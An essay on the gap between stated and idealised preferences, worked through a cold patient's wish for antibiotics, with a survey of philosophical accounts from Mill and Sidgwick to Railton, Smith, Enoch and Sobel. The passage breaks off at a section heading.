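# Stated and idealised preferences: false beliefs, wrong causal models and limited deliberation

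## The gap between stated and idealised preferences

People often ask for things that they would not ask for if they knew the facts, understood cause and effect, or had thought for longer. An idealised preference is the preference a person would have after some such correction. Philosophers use idealised preferences to explain what is good for a person, economists use them to judge whether a policy leaves people better off, and political theorists encounter them when asking what a vote shows about the public's will. People in each field disagree about whether the present or the corrected preference should count, and about what "corrected" means.

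Suppose a patient with a cold asks for antibiotics, and values a cure at 10 and the drug's side effects at −2. Antibiotics act on bacteria, not viruses, and there is a 5 per cent chance that this cold is bacterial. The expected value of taking the drug is then 0.05 × 10 − 2 = −1.5, so by the patient's own valuation it is better to go without.

Three patients might all ask for the drug for different reasons. Patient A thinks the chance of a bacterial infection is 80 per cent, which makes the drug look worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = +6. Patient B knows that the chance is 5 per cent but thinks antibiotics also cure 60 per cent of viral infections, and so values the drug at 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.6 × 10 − 2 = +4.2. Patient C has every fact right but forgets about the side effects when deciding, which leaves +0.5. The patients agree on what a cure is worth and how bad the side effects are, but a remark that would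 change one patient's mind would have no effect on the other two.

### Stated, actual, informed and ideal preferences

A stated preference is what a person, as they are now, says or votes that they want. An actual preference is what the person wants, whether or not they say so. The two can differ, as when a patient asks for antibiotics only because a spouse insisted. In the main example they are the same, and the gap that matters is between them and the idealised preference.

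Preferences can be idealised to different degrees. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) classifies theories on which a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of their preferences by which preferences they count. A preference is satisfied in this sense if the preferred state of affairs comes about, even if the person feels nothing. Actual-preference theories count the preferences people happen to have. Informed-preference theories count those that people are able to form from accurate information and considered judgement about their options. Ideal-preference theories count those that people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. One family of ideal-preference theories is known as full-information theories.

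The informed and ideal versions both require information and consistency, such as transitivity (anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z). The informed version is less strict. It allows incomplete information and some inconsistency, and the amount of information required may vary with the person and the choice.

A patient's ideal preference can be the opposite of their informed one. In the antibiotics case, an informed patient knows that the chance of a bacterial infection is 5 per cent and declines the drug. A patient with complete information knows whether their own infection is bacterial. For nineteen patients in twenty it is not, and the drug is worth −2. For the twentieth it is, and the drug is worth +8, so that patient's informed preference is against the drug and their ideal preference is strongly for it. "What the patient would want if they knew better" therefore depends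 on how much better they are assumed to know. Fumagalli defends the informed version and regards the ideal one as untenable.

### Ends and means

Patients' preferences for antibiotics are almost always instrumental, meaning that they want the drug for what they believe it will bring about. An intrinsic preference is for something in itself, such as feeling well or avoiding nausea. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives the example of Ahmed, who wants to catch the 7pm train and wrongly believes that he must leave the house at 6pm to do so. He therefore prefers leaving at 6 to leaving at 6.30, even though 6.30 would be early enough and he would otherwise rather stay at home longer. His preference is defective by his own standards, and we can see this without judging whether he should want to catch the train.

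*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim 2016) draws the same distinction between direct judgements, about outcomes people care about for their own sake, and indirect judgements, about the things that lead to those outcomes. In its example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas, which she likes more than apples, so she takes it. If she had looked again, she would have taken the red one. Her mistake is in her indirect judgement about the boxes, not in her taste in fruit. Bernheim claims that the evidence of human error from behavioural economics casts doubt only on indirect judgements.

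This fits an older position in philosophy. Followers of David Hume argue that one can criticise a preference only if it is inconsistent or if it derives from other preferences by way of beliefs, in which case the criticism seems ultimately to be of the beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) also covers philosophers who disagree. Some hold that preferences are themselves a kind of belief, and others appeal to second-order preferences, like those of a smoker who would rather not want to smoke.

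Richard Jeffrey's model of preference change, which the same entry describes, turns the Humean picture into arithmetic. A person assigns a utility u to each complete way the world might be. The value U(X) of an option is the average of u over the worlds in which the person takes that option, weighted by probability. On accepting a new fact E, the person values X at U(E and X), with u unchanged. For the patients, u is 8 for taking the drug with a bacterial infection, −2 for taking it with a viral one, and 0 for going without. Patient A's 80 per cent gives 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 2 = +6. If A learns for certain that the infection is viral, the value drops to −2 and the preference flips, although A's values have not moved. (Jeffrey's simple version covers only facts learned with certainty. Going from 80 per cent to 5 per cent needs a more general rule for updating probabilities.)

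### Why the gap matters

According to Bernheim, standard welfare economics rests on three premises: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, stable and coherent preferences govern our judgements, and those preferences guide our choices. These premises make welfare easier to assess, because an economist can find out whether Norma is better off with a salad than with a sandwich just by finding out which she would choose. By this method, however, each of the three patients counts as better off with a drug that leaves them 1.5 worse off by their own valuation. Bernheim therefore proposes that we always defer to people's direct judgements, but defer to their indirect judgements only when these are correctly informed.

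Regulators face the same problem in practice. Sunstein (2019), in *Back to Mill*, proposes that they presume in favour of respecting people's choices about their own lives, but only where those choices are adequately informed. Much then depends on what counts as adequate. A corrected preference also may not always exist. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that Thaler and Sunstein, in *Nudge*, measure error against people's own "purified" preferences, while behavioural economists find that people have no stable ranking of options to purify. Bernheim is sympathetic to that finding and suspects that people often weigh up the many sides of their experience only when asked to choose, and that the weights shift with the setting. His response is to accept partial answers. If a person would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending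 on how one frames the question, we can say only that it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to them.

The gap is harder to see in voting because ballots don't record voters' reasons. If patients A, B and C voted on whether clinics should hand out antibiotics for colds, the motion would pass 3–0, and each voter who then took the drug would be worse off. In *Interests and Theories in Constitutional Choice*, Vanberg and Buchanan (1989) argue that preferences over political rules combine an interest component, which concerns outcomes, and a theory component, which concerns how a rule would work. They connect the first with politics as a contract and the second with politics as dialogue. This seems right for the patients, who have no conflicting interests to bargain over and could learn a fair amount from a conversation. Voters mostly decide on means to other ends, so the theory component is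 probably large.

### A model of choice

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, offer a model in which each kind of error has a definite place. A person picks an action x from a set of options X. What the person cares about intrinsically is a list of consequences, y. Given the available information I, each action leads to the various possible consequences with certain probabilities, and F(y | x, I) stands for that mapping from actions to consequences. The last element, u, is the person's standard of value, which ranks whole distributions of consequences. The best choice is the x in X that makes

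u(F(· | x, I))

as large as possible. For the patient with a cold, X contains taking the drug and going without. F puts the chance of a cure from the drug at 5 per cent and attaches the side effects to it, and u comes to 10 times the chance of a cure, minus 2 if there are side effects. (The general model does not require u to be an average of this sort. People may weigh risk in other ways.)

Someone making a real choice works with their own versions of these three things. They may take the options to be Z when they are X, the mapping to be G when it is F, or their standard of value to be v when it is u. Bernheim and colleagues accordingly distinguish three failures:

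- Characterisation failure is a wrong picture of the problem: (Z, G) ≠ (X, F). A patient who does not realise that rest and a painkiller are an option has too small a Z. A patient with mistaken ideas about what the drug will do has the wrong G.
- Judgement failure is the use of the wrong standard of value: v ≠ u.
- Optimisation failure is failing to find or choose the best option, given the picture and the standard one has.

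The model classes both Patient A and Patient B as cases of characterisation failure because G contains only the overall chance that the drug brings a cure. That chance depends on how likely the infection is to be bacterial and on the share of infections of each type that the drug cures. The true figure is 5 per cent. Patient A puts it at 80 per cent, and Patient B puts it at 5 + 95 × 0.6 = 62 per cent. Both have a G with too high a chance of a cure, and that may be all an economist needs to know to decide whether their choices are a good guide to their welfare.

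But it is not enough to correct them, because Patient A has a false belief about how things are, while Patient B has a wrong causal model, a mistake about what an action would bring about. Suppose the doctor runs a test that rules out bacteria. Patient A now values the drug at −2 and goes home. Patient B still expects it to work on six viruses in ten, and therefore values it at +4 and asks for it again.

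| | Chance of bacteria | Viral infections cured | Side effects counted | Value of the drug | Value after a test rules out bacteria | What would correct the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct view | 5% | 0% | 2 | −1.5 | −2 | – |
| Patient A | 80% | 0% | 2 | +6 | −2 | The true chance, or the test |
| Patient B | 5% | 60% | 2 | +4.2 | +4 | An account of what antibiotics act on |
| Patient C | 5% | 0% | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | A prompt to weigh the side effects |

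The correction need not be perfect. Patient A stops wanting the drug once they put the chance of bacteria below 20 per cent, and Patient B once they put the drug's cure rate for viruses below about 16 per cent. This is one reason to think that modest information will often be enough where ideal-preference theorists ask for omniscience.

Judgement failure differs from the other kinds of failure because Bernheim and colleagues can define it but doubt that anyone could prove a case of it. Their example is the claim that people drink too many sugary drinks because they give too little weight to health. One might show that the drinkers care about health but never consider it, hold false beliefs about the risks, or misunderstand what those risks mean for the length and quality of life. Each finding would be good evidence that they drink too much, but it would be evidence of characterisation failure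 rather than judgement failure. If someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drink is worth it, no further facts could show that they are mistaken. Similarly, a hypothetical Patient D has thought about the side effects and minds them very little, valuing them at −0.3. The drug is worth 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 to this patient, who asks for it, is making no mistake that a doctor could point to, and looks to the doctor exactly like Patient C.

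This framework differs from a theory of informed preference in two ways. First, Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if a planner with the *same information* and objectives as the chooser, but a perfect ability to optimise, would choose differently. If Patient A's estimate of 80 per cent were a sensible inference from the little information A had, then on a strict reading the choice would not be improvable, even though A's informed preference would still be to go without the drug. Second, they avoid the word "mistake". A feverish patient who decides by a rough rule, because careful thought is not worth the effort, may be acting sensibly, even though someone with more energy could choose better on the patient's behalf. A bad process can also lead to a good choice. If the true chance of bacteria were 50 per cent, the drug would be worth +3, and Patient A would be right to ask for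 it even though A's reason was wrong.

### Where the categories blur

Limited deliberation, the third source of error, is a failure to think through, compare or combine considerations that one already has or could easily reach. Most of it falls under optimisation failure. Bernheim and colleagues mention people who knowingly look at only some of their options, and people who settle for a rough approximation of their own values because applying the true ones takes effort. Patient C is harder to place. Ask C whether antibiotics have side effects and C will say yes, so C's knowledge matches F. But the picture from which C chose had no side effects in it, and by the reasoning of the sugary-drinks example, not considering a consequence that one cares about counts as characterisation failure. Either label is defensible. What matters in practice is that a quiz on the facts would catch A and B and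 let C through. (How well such quizzes and other methods detect mistakes is something Bernheim and colleagues went on to test.)

Real patients resemble all three. UK Health Security Agency researchers surveyed over 500 parents in England whose children had had symptoms of ear infection, and 36 per cent assumed that children always need antibiotics for these infections, when as few as one in five do. That is close to Patient A's error. Patient B's error is even more common. In *Public knowledge, beliefs and behaviours related to antimicrobial resistance and antibiotics*, Shields, Epton and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies from high-income countries and found that on average about 52 per cent of respondents thought antibiotics work on viruses, and 44 per cent thought they work on colds or flu. These are simple averages over surveys with different questions and samples, so they are only rough.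 In the same review, about 36 per cent did not know that antibiotics have side effects. To reach Patient C's +0.5, these people would need new information, as Patient A does, rather than just a reminder.

A survey in an inner-city emergency department offers evidence about people who know the facts about antibiotics and ask for them anyway. *Germs Are Germs, and Why Not Take a Risk* (Broniatowski, Klein and Reyna, 2015) separated two reasons patients might want antibiotics. One is the belief that "germs are germs", which ignores the difference between viruses and bacteria. The other is the thought that someone who already feels bad might as well take the chance. More than three quarters agreed with the second thought, including patients who knew that antibiotics fail against viruses, according to *Have a cold?*, the researchers' own account of the work in The Conversation. With a 5 per cent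 chance of a cure and no side effects, that thought would be sound, since an expected value of +0.5 is better than nothing, and it is mistaken only because antibiotics do have side effects.

Some of these cases may not be due to limited deliberation, though. In an Australian survey reported in *A mixed methods study to understand patient expectations for antibiotics*, 19.5 per cent of respondents would expect antibiotics for a cold or flu, despite good general knowledge of what the drugs do. The paper tentatively attributes this to a custom of not leaving the doctor empty-handed. If that is right, some of these people want something that the antibiotics example leaves out, and they may be closer to Patient D than to Patient C.

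The line between false beliefs and wrong causal models is also less firm than it looks in the table. Patient B's causal error can be stated as a false belief, that antibiotics cure most viral infections, and any causal model could be written out as a list of beliefs in this way. Ahmed's error about the train is a false belief if described as a mistake about how long the journey takes, and a causal error if described as a mistake about what leaving at 6.30 would lead to. The distinction therefore has to rest on what the belief is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives two examples. A person who believes that fluoride prevents cavities prefers fluoride toothpaste, and will probably stop preferring it if they stop believing this. A person's wish to win a trip to Florida depends on what they expect the weather there to be, which winning the trip does not affect.

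The distinction is blurred but worth keeping, because causal beliefs can survive the correction of particular facts, and people carry them from one case to the next. Sievert, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery attributions and future expectations for antibiotics after precautionary prescribing*, asked 2,448 British adults to imagine taking antibiotics for an ear infection and then recovering. Participants rated what had cured them on a scale from 0 (their immune system) to 100 (the drug). The average rating was 73 among those given no statistics and 61 among those whose imaginary doctor had said that such infections usually clear up by themselves and that antibiotics were ineffective in this case. The information helped, but on average people still gave the drug more of the credit. Participants who credited it more also had higher expectations of antibiotics for a later, unrelated illness,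 although the correlation was small (0.11).

Thinking for longer can expose errors of either kind, even without new information. Patient A might recall that the whole office has had the same cold and conclude that it is probably a virus. Patient B might remember earlier colds that went away just as fast without a prescription. A patient can also make more than one error. Someone with both A's false belief and C's blind spot values the drug at +8. Telling this patient only the true chance of bacteria lowers the value to +0.5, and mentioning only the side effects lowers it to +6. The patient still asks for antibiotics in both cases, so a doctor who made only one correction could easily conclude that the patient really wanted them.

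## How philosophers define an idealised preference

A doctor who asks what a patient "really" wants has to decide which errors to correct, and how far. Philosophers have proposed answers since the nineteenth century, mostly as accounts of what is good for a person. These answers share the form "x is better for someone than y if they would prefer x under conditions C". Philosophers disagree about C, and about whether the idealised person should choose for themselves or for the ignorant person they used to be.

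### Mill and Sidgwick

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill holds that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one preferred by all or almost all competent judges, people who have experienced both, when they leave moral obligation aside. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, applies the test to one person's well-being. If someone fully acquainted with x and y prefers x for its own sake, x is better for them, whatever other properties x and y have. The test corrects false beliefs about what things are like. Sobel's examples are a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, and someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste.

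Acquaintance does less to correct causal errors. Patient B, who thinks that antibiotics cure most viral infections, may have had ten colds with the drug and ten without, and still credit the drug with the ten recoveries that followed it. Mill's test is for things people want for their own sake, and hardly anyone wants an antibiotic for its own sake, so this isn't quite an objection to Mill. But most everyday preferences are for means, which limits what the test can do for them.

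Henry Sidgwick filled this gap in *The Methods of Ethics* by defining a person's good on the whole as what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to them and adequately realised those consequences in imagination. In the same discussion, he refers to "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". With such a forecast, Patient B would foresee the same week of coughing with or without the drug, and some nausea with it. B would not have to learn *why* the drug fails. The forecast gives B the predictions of a correct causal model but not the model itself, so it is enough for this choice but won't help B with the next illness.

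Heathwood writes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that Sidgwick did not accept this view in the end. It later inspired John Rawls, who held that a person's good depends on the plan of life they would choose after reflecting carefully, in light of all the relevant facts, on what it would be like to carry out each plan.

### Brandt, Harsanyi and Griffin

Knowing a fact is often not enough to change a desire. Many smokers know that smoking is harmful and still want to smoke. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt therefore proposed testing desires by a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when it could affect the desire. Nobody uses rewards, prestige or loaded language to influence the person. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or arise from it,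 and irrational if it would die out. For example, someone who has avoided dogs since one bit them at the age of four might lose the aversion after enough vivid reflection on how rarely dogs bite.

Cognitive psychotherapy works well for Patient C, who knows that antibiotics have side effects but forgets them when deciding. It works less well for a craving that is merely persistent, because a craving that remains after every repetition of the facts counts as rational, whatever the reason it remains.

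Brandt also limited the information to what the science of the time accepted and what publicly accessible evidence supported. This makes the preference closer to an informed one than an ideal one. Without a test, for example, the one patient in twenty whose cold is bacterial would still decline the drug.

The economist John Harsanyi came to the subject through the problem of adding up preferences. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which their behaviour reveals, from their true preferences, which they would have if they possessed all the relevant factual information, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi also accepted a principle he called preference autonomy, that the ultimate criterion of what is good for someone is, in words that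 Heathwood quotes, "his own wants and his own preferences". He could hold both views because he considered true preferences to be the person's own. For social decisions, Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences, such as those from envy and sadism. This exclusion goes beyond correcting errors, since a sadist may have every fact right.

In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin defines informed desires as those that a person forms by appreciating the nature of the things desired. This definition mentions only the object of the desire, not the whole state of the world. But Griffin saw a difficulty with giving people what they would want if they appreciated everything. In a passage that Heathwood quotes, Griffin imagines someone giving him caviar now. He might want it if his palate were trained, but it isn't, so the gift doesn't benefit him. A person may need the same education to benefit from satisfying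 a desire as to form it.

### Railton's adviser

The usual solution to the caviar problem is to ask what the educated person would want for their original self, rather than for themselves as they are now. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines giving an ordinary person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full "factual and nomological" information (particular facts and laws of nature) about A's body, mind, history and circumstances. The result is A+, whose reasoning from ends to means is also faultless. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want, or to seek, if he were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances.

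Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make this worse. So he would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids, even though he knows Lonnie would not enjoy them much. Lonnie has a false belief about his present state and a wrong causal model of how milk would affect it, which are two of the three sources of error. If a doctor told him only that he was dehydrated, he might drink more milk, because he still would not know that it would make the dehydration worse.

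In a footnote, Railton gives a reason to separate the adviser, A+, from the person advised, A. A+ presumably wants no more information for himself, because he has it all and knows that he does. If A's good were whatever A+ wanted for himself, learning could never be good for A, which is absurd. But A+ might still want himself to want more knowledge if he were in A's place.

In the antibiotics example, suppose Patient A has a viral cold but thinks the chance of bacteria is 80 per cent, and can take a test whose discomfort counts for −0.5. A fully informed version of A already knows the result and so would not want the test for themselves. But the actual A is about to take a useless drug and lose 2, and with the test would give up the drug and lose only 0.5. As long as A's wants follow A's beliefs, the adviser has good reason to want A to want the test, though the adviser might prefer that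 A simply stopped wanting antibiotics. Patient B would still take the drug after a viral result, for a total of −2.5, so an adviser would rather B sought an explanation of what antibiotics act on than the test.

The general mistake, which philosophers call the conditional fallacy, is to define something by what would be true under certain conditions when those conditions would change the thing itself. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes Railton's theory as designed to avoid it. Separating the idealised self from the actual self also helps with Griffin's caviar, since an educated Griffin could want caviar for himself but want his actual self to have something else.

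Railton thinks clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his constitution, his tastes and the effects of various drinks, which Railton calls the reduction basis. The adviser's wishes reflect those facts, but they don't make the liquids good for him. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. A physicist with full information would put the probability of an event at one fifth because its objective chance is one fifth, not the other way round.

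Railton offers a partial answer to how we could know what such an adviser would want. We often know how one small correction would change a desire, and we could perhaps reach A+ by a long series of small corrections, provided that their order makes no difference. He calls this a big "if". The order makes no difference for the patients, since someone who makes both A's and C's errors starts at +8 and arrives at −1.5 whichever error the doctor corrects first. This is because the corrections don't change what the patient thinks a cure or a bout of nausea is worth. The order may matter when information changes a person's tastes, as it would in educating a palate. Several philosophers, including Sobel, have also doubted that a single standpoint could take in all the information.

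### Lewis and Smith

David Lewis asked about value in general rather than one person's good. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of a 1989 paper, begins from the idea that values are whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that for Lewis, valuing a thing is desiring to desire it, and the ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance. "We" may be all of us or, in the limiting case, only the speaker. If a smoker vividly imagines life with and without cigarettes and still wishes not to want to smoke, then smoking is not a value for that smoker, however strong the craving.

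Lewis requires much less information than Railton does. Sobel notes that Lewis's idealised person needs completely accurate powers of imagination but does not need to know all the true propositions. Some errors therefore remain uncorrected. Patient A can accurately imagine what it is like to take antibiotics and recover, or to take them and go on coughing. A is wrong about which outcome is likely, and imagining them cannot correct that error.

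Michael Smith used idealisation to address a puzzle about morality. In his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), the symposium that included Lewis's paper, he set out three claims that are each plausible but seem to conflict: moral judgements express beliefs, they are necessarily connected with being motivated, and motivation involves desires. Smith's solution, developed in *The Moral Problem* (1994), is that to judge an act desirable is to believe that one would desire it if one were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly.

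Smith packs more into deliberation than the others do. His rational person doesn't just picture the options but also tries to make their desires into a coherent and unified whole, acquiring general desires that would justify the particular ones and dropping those that fit nowhere. He expected fully rational people to converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. (Convergence also matters in coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for combining what everyone would want if they knew more and thought faster.)

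Like Railton, Smith treats the ideal self as an adviser. In one of his examples, a squash player is furious after a humiliating defeat. If he were perfectly rational, he would cross the court and shake the winner's hand. But if the actual player got that close, he would probably hit the winner with his racket, so his rational self wants him to leave. The adviser is allowing for the player's weak self-control, whereas Lonnie's problem was ignorance.

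### Where the definitions differ

| | False beliefs | Wrong causal models | Limited deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Corrected, about what each option is like | No separate condition | Comparison by people who know both options |
| Sidgwick | Corrected, about every outcome | Named: all consequences foreseen | Consequences realised in imagination |
| Brandt | Corrected as far as available evidence goes | Part of the science of the day | Vivid, repeated and timely attention to the facts |
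| Harsanyi | Corrected by all relevant facts | Part of the relevant facts | The greatest possible care, in a suitable state of mind |
| Griffin | Corrected, about the thing desired | Part of understanding the thing | Appreciation of its nature |
| Railton | Corrected by full information | Named: laws as well as facts | Unlimited thought and imagination, faultless choice of means |
| Lewis | Corrected, about what a thing would be like | No separate condition | Full imagination, then a desire about desires |
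| Smith | Corrected, with all relevant truths added | Part of the relevant truths | Imagination, and a search for coherence among desires |

All eight definitions correct false beliefs, although Mill's and Lewis's correct only beliefs about what something is like. Only Sidgwick and Railton name causal knowledge. Most of the others include it implicitly in "information" or "the facts". This is enough if the facts include what would happen under each course of action, because someone who knows that has no mistakes about causes left to correct. But if "the facts" means only how things stand now, someone can know them all and still be wrong about causes, like Patient B, who has all of those facts after the test and still wants the drug.

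The definitions differ most in the last column. Brandt requires a person to attend to the facts repeatedly, Harsanyi requires care and calm, and Smith requires the person's desires to be coherent with one another. These requirements can lead to different results. Greaves and Lederman mention someone who prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream. Mill's judge could know all three intimately and still have these cyclic preferences. Brandt's therapy might or might not remove the cycle, depending on how repeated reflection happens to change the desires. Smith's fully rational person would have to remove it.

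Greaves and Lederman also observe that some theorists require idealised preferences to agree with the person's actual fundamental values, while others let those values change if idealisation would change them. The simple model of the three patients takes the first approach, since it holds the worth of a cure and the badness of side effects fixed. Brandt takes the second, and designed cognitive psychotherapy partly to find out which intrinsic desires would disappear through it.

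### The dispute over why to idealise

All these accounts, except perhaps Mill's, fit subjectivism, the view that things are good for us because we want them in the right way. But it is not obvious why a subjectivist should look beyond what we want now. Enoch (2005) raises this challenge in *Why idealize?* with an analogy, which Sobel describes in a reply. We have good reason to charge a watch's battery and have its mechanism cleaned, because a watch that works better is more likely to show the right time. This is a good reason only because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it a certain time, any reading would be right and repairs would be pointless.

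Correcting a person's desires seems like repairing a watch so that it tracks the time more accurately. But if corrected desires track what is good for the person, the good exists independently of them and subjectivism is false. If desires instead create the good, it is hard to see what is wrong with the uncorrected ones. Enoch concludes that subjectivists have a natural reason to count actual desires and no good reason to count idealised ones, even though counting actual desires gives hopeless results and counting idealised ones gives better results.

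Enoch does not think better verdicts are enough, because one could construct many theories that give the same ones. He also considers Lewis's argument from ordinary practice, that when we wonder whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully and trust our desires more afterwards. Enoch answers that we do this because we implicitly believe, perhaps falsely, in values independent of our desires. He makes an exception for revisionary theories, on which ordinary thinking about value is confused and needs to be replaced. This exception is large because, as Sobel points out, Brandt, Railton and Lewis all offered their theories as revisionary.

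Sobel accepts that idealisation needs something independent to get right, and he thinks this is the plain facts about what an option would be like. He compares idealisation to a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream. The testers would clear the taster's palate between flavours, make sure the taster was equally hungry for each, and vary the order. They could do this without knowing which flavour was the favourite, and without thinking that there was one the taster *ought* to like. The precautions ensure that the taster responds to the ice cream and not to a trace of toothpaste. Sobel argues that, in the same way, a desire that depends on a false picture of an option is a desire for the option as falsely imagined, so we should count only informed desires because they are for the option as it really is.

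He also doubts that anyone idealises just to reach a verdict they had already settled on. Critics of full-information theories often complain that we can hardly know what such an idealised person would want, so these theories would be a strange choice for someone trying to guarantee a particular verdict. He does not accept that a good would be alien to us if it did not answer to our present desires. People who ask locals for the best restaurant do not find it threatening that the answer will change what they want. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

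### Testing the arguments on each correction

Enoch and Sobel argue about idealisation as a whole, but their arguments apply more strongly to some errors than to others. Patient A's false belief seems to me the easiest error to justify correcting, because A wants the drug *as* a cure. That want sets the standard the drug has to meet, and whether the drug meets it is an independent fact.

The watch analogy therefore supports the correction. The patient's desire corresponds to the watch, and it should track the patient's own wish to get better, so the argument does not require a good independent of what people want.

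Sobel discusses a theory of this sort by Donald Hubin, who counts only a person's actual intrinsic desires and uses information to find the means to them. In a note that Sobel quotes, Enoch objects that singling out intrinsic desires needs a rationale just as much as idealising does. Enoch's demand seems too strict for means, because Patient A would readily agree that an antibiotic that cures nothing is not worth having. Heathwood uses the example of someone with an unsuspected allergy who longs for cherry pie to show what a theory can explain without idealising. On an unidealised theory, eating the pie is good in itself for that person but bad overall, because the illness will frustrate many later desires, such as going for a hike. The theorist does not have to guess whether the longing would vanish with full information.

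The same defence covers Patient B's causal error, perhaps even more clearly, since a drug's effect on a virus doesn't depend on anyone's desires. Sobel's argument has to be extended to cover this case. Knowing what it would be like to take the drug doesn't help B, who may have taken it many times but needs to know what would have happened without it. If "what the option would be like" includes its consequences compared with those of the alternatives, Sobel's argument applies, and it then justifies Sidgwick's forecast more directly than it justifies Railton's knowledge of laws.

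The dispute is harder to settle when information would change what a person wants for its own sake. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines David, who is miserable abroad and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. If David already loves music, he has a reason to go, but the reason comes from his present state of mind. If only a fully informed David would love it, Zhuang doubts that this gives the actual David any reason to go. Sobel would answer as a parent might, "try it, you might like it". That answer is good if David would enjoy the festival tonight, but much weaker if he would first need years of listening, as in Griffin's similar example of caviar.

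Limited deliberation covers two problems. The first is a lapse of attention, like Patient C's. Sobel can deal with this, since he wants people to have an option "squarely and accurately in mind" when they form the desire that counts. The second is inconsistency, as when someone prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream. They may know exactly what each dessert is like, so they would learn nothing from a better forecast. To become consistent, they must give up at least one of the three preferences. If they give up only one, the dessert it ranked lower becomes their favourite, so dropping the preference for ice cream over pie makes pie the favourite.

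Enoch's question is especially hard to answer here, because if one of these rankings is correct, something must make it correct, and neither the desserts nor the person's present desires seem to. Sobel mentions another possible rationale, that better-informed desires are those of a more rational person, and this could be extended to coherent desires. But he sets it aside as not what most subjectivists had in mind, and even if extended, it would support having a consistent ranking but wouldn't select one of the three. Anyone who takes the results of careful deliberation as the benchmark has to say which way of resolving such conflicts counts, or accept that a person can have several idealised preferences about the same choice.

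## Objections to full information and ideal advisers

Many of the objections to idealised preferences are thought experiments, which are better at refuting definitions than at guiding practice. The definition "x is good for someone if and only if they would want it with full information" covers every possible person and every possible x, so a single coherent counterexample refutes it, however far-fetched. But we can't learn from a counterexample how often the definition fails for real people, and a doctor who uses informed preferences as a rule of thumb can accept some exceptions.

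Thought experiments also depend on the reader's verdict, and the reader may be judging the wrong thing. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, discusses John Rawls's example of a man who wants only to count the blades of grass on well-trimmed lawns. Most people feel that his life lacks something. Heathwood suggests that they are judging how excellent the life is rather than how good it is for the man, and that we would probably harm him by stopping him. Discussing a cruder example, he also warns against imagining ourselves in the story with our present desires. If a verdict survives these checks and still conflicts with a definition, we have to give up either the verdict or the definition, and the thought experiment doesn't settle which.

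### One mind and many lives

Railton's adviser has to know what every life open to a person would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this makes the approach unworkable. Suppose someone could become either a monk or a touring musician. An adviser who relied on reports of the two lives would miss much of what it is like to live them. An adviser who lived one and then the other would start the second with memories of the first, and thirty years of touring would change what it is like to live in a silent monastery. Sobel later gave the smaller example of first kisses. Someone who has had several kisses cannot experience another as a person who had never kissed anyone would.

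Perhaps the adviser could forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel worries that the adviser might then judge differently at different times, with no reason to trust one verdict over another.

Connie Rosati made a related argument in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Norlin (1995) explains in a review that a person would have the same tastes after eating liquorice ice cream as after eating peach, but someone who decides whether to spend their life attending to other people's feelings or stubbornly ignoring them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that they had no independent personality on which to base a preference for either. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine,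 not that one is impossible.

It is also doubtful that living a life always puts someone in the best position to judge it. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an online essay that applies Sobel's objections to coherent extrapolated volition, points out that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he does not want this to count as a reason to give him heroin. He would prefer an adviser who judged possible experiences by his present values. Such an adviser would not need to live every life, but relying on present values defeats part of the purpose of idealisation, since a person who has never tasted pineapple has no present desire for it.

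Sobel also fears that an adviser used to near-perfect lives might conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead. The same commenter traces this to the human habit of feeling losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. An adviser who simply compared outcomes would not share this habit, and even one who did might not favour death, because death would be a still bigger loss.

A defender of idealised preferences could also accept that some lives have no ranking. If some well-informed versions of a person would choose the monastery and others the tour, perhaps neither life is better for that person. The definition can still be useful in easier cases. Patients who want antibiotics for a cold, for example, only have to compare a week of coughing with a week of coughing and nausea, and most adults have experienced both.

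### When the adviser is a stranger

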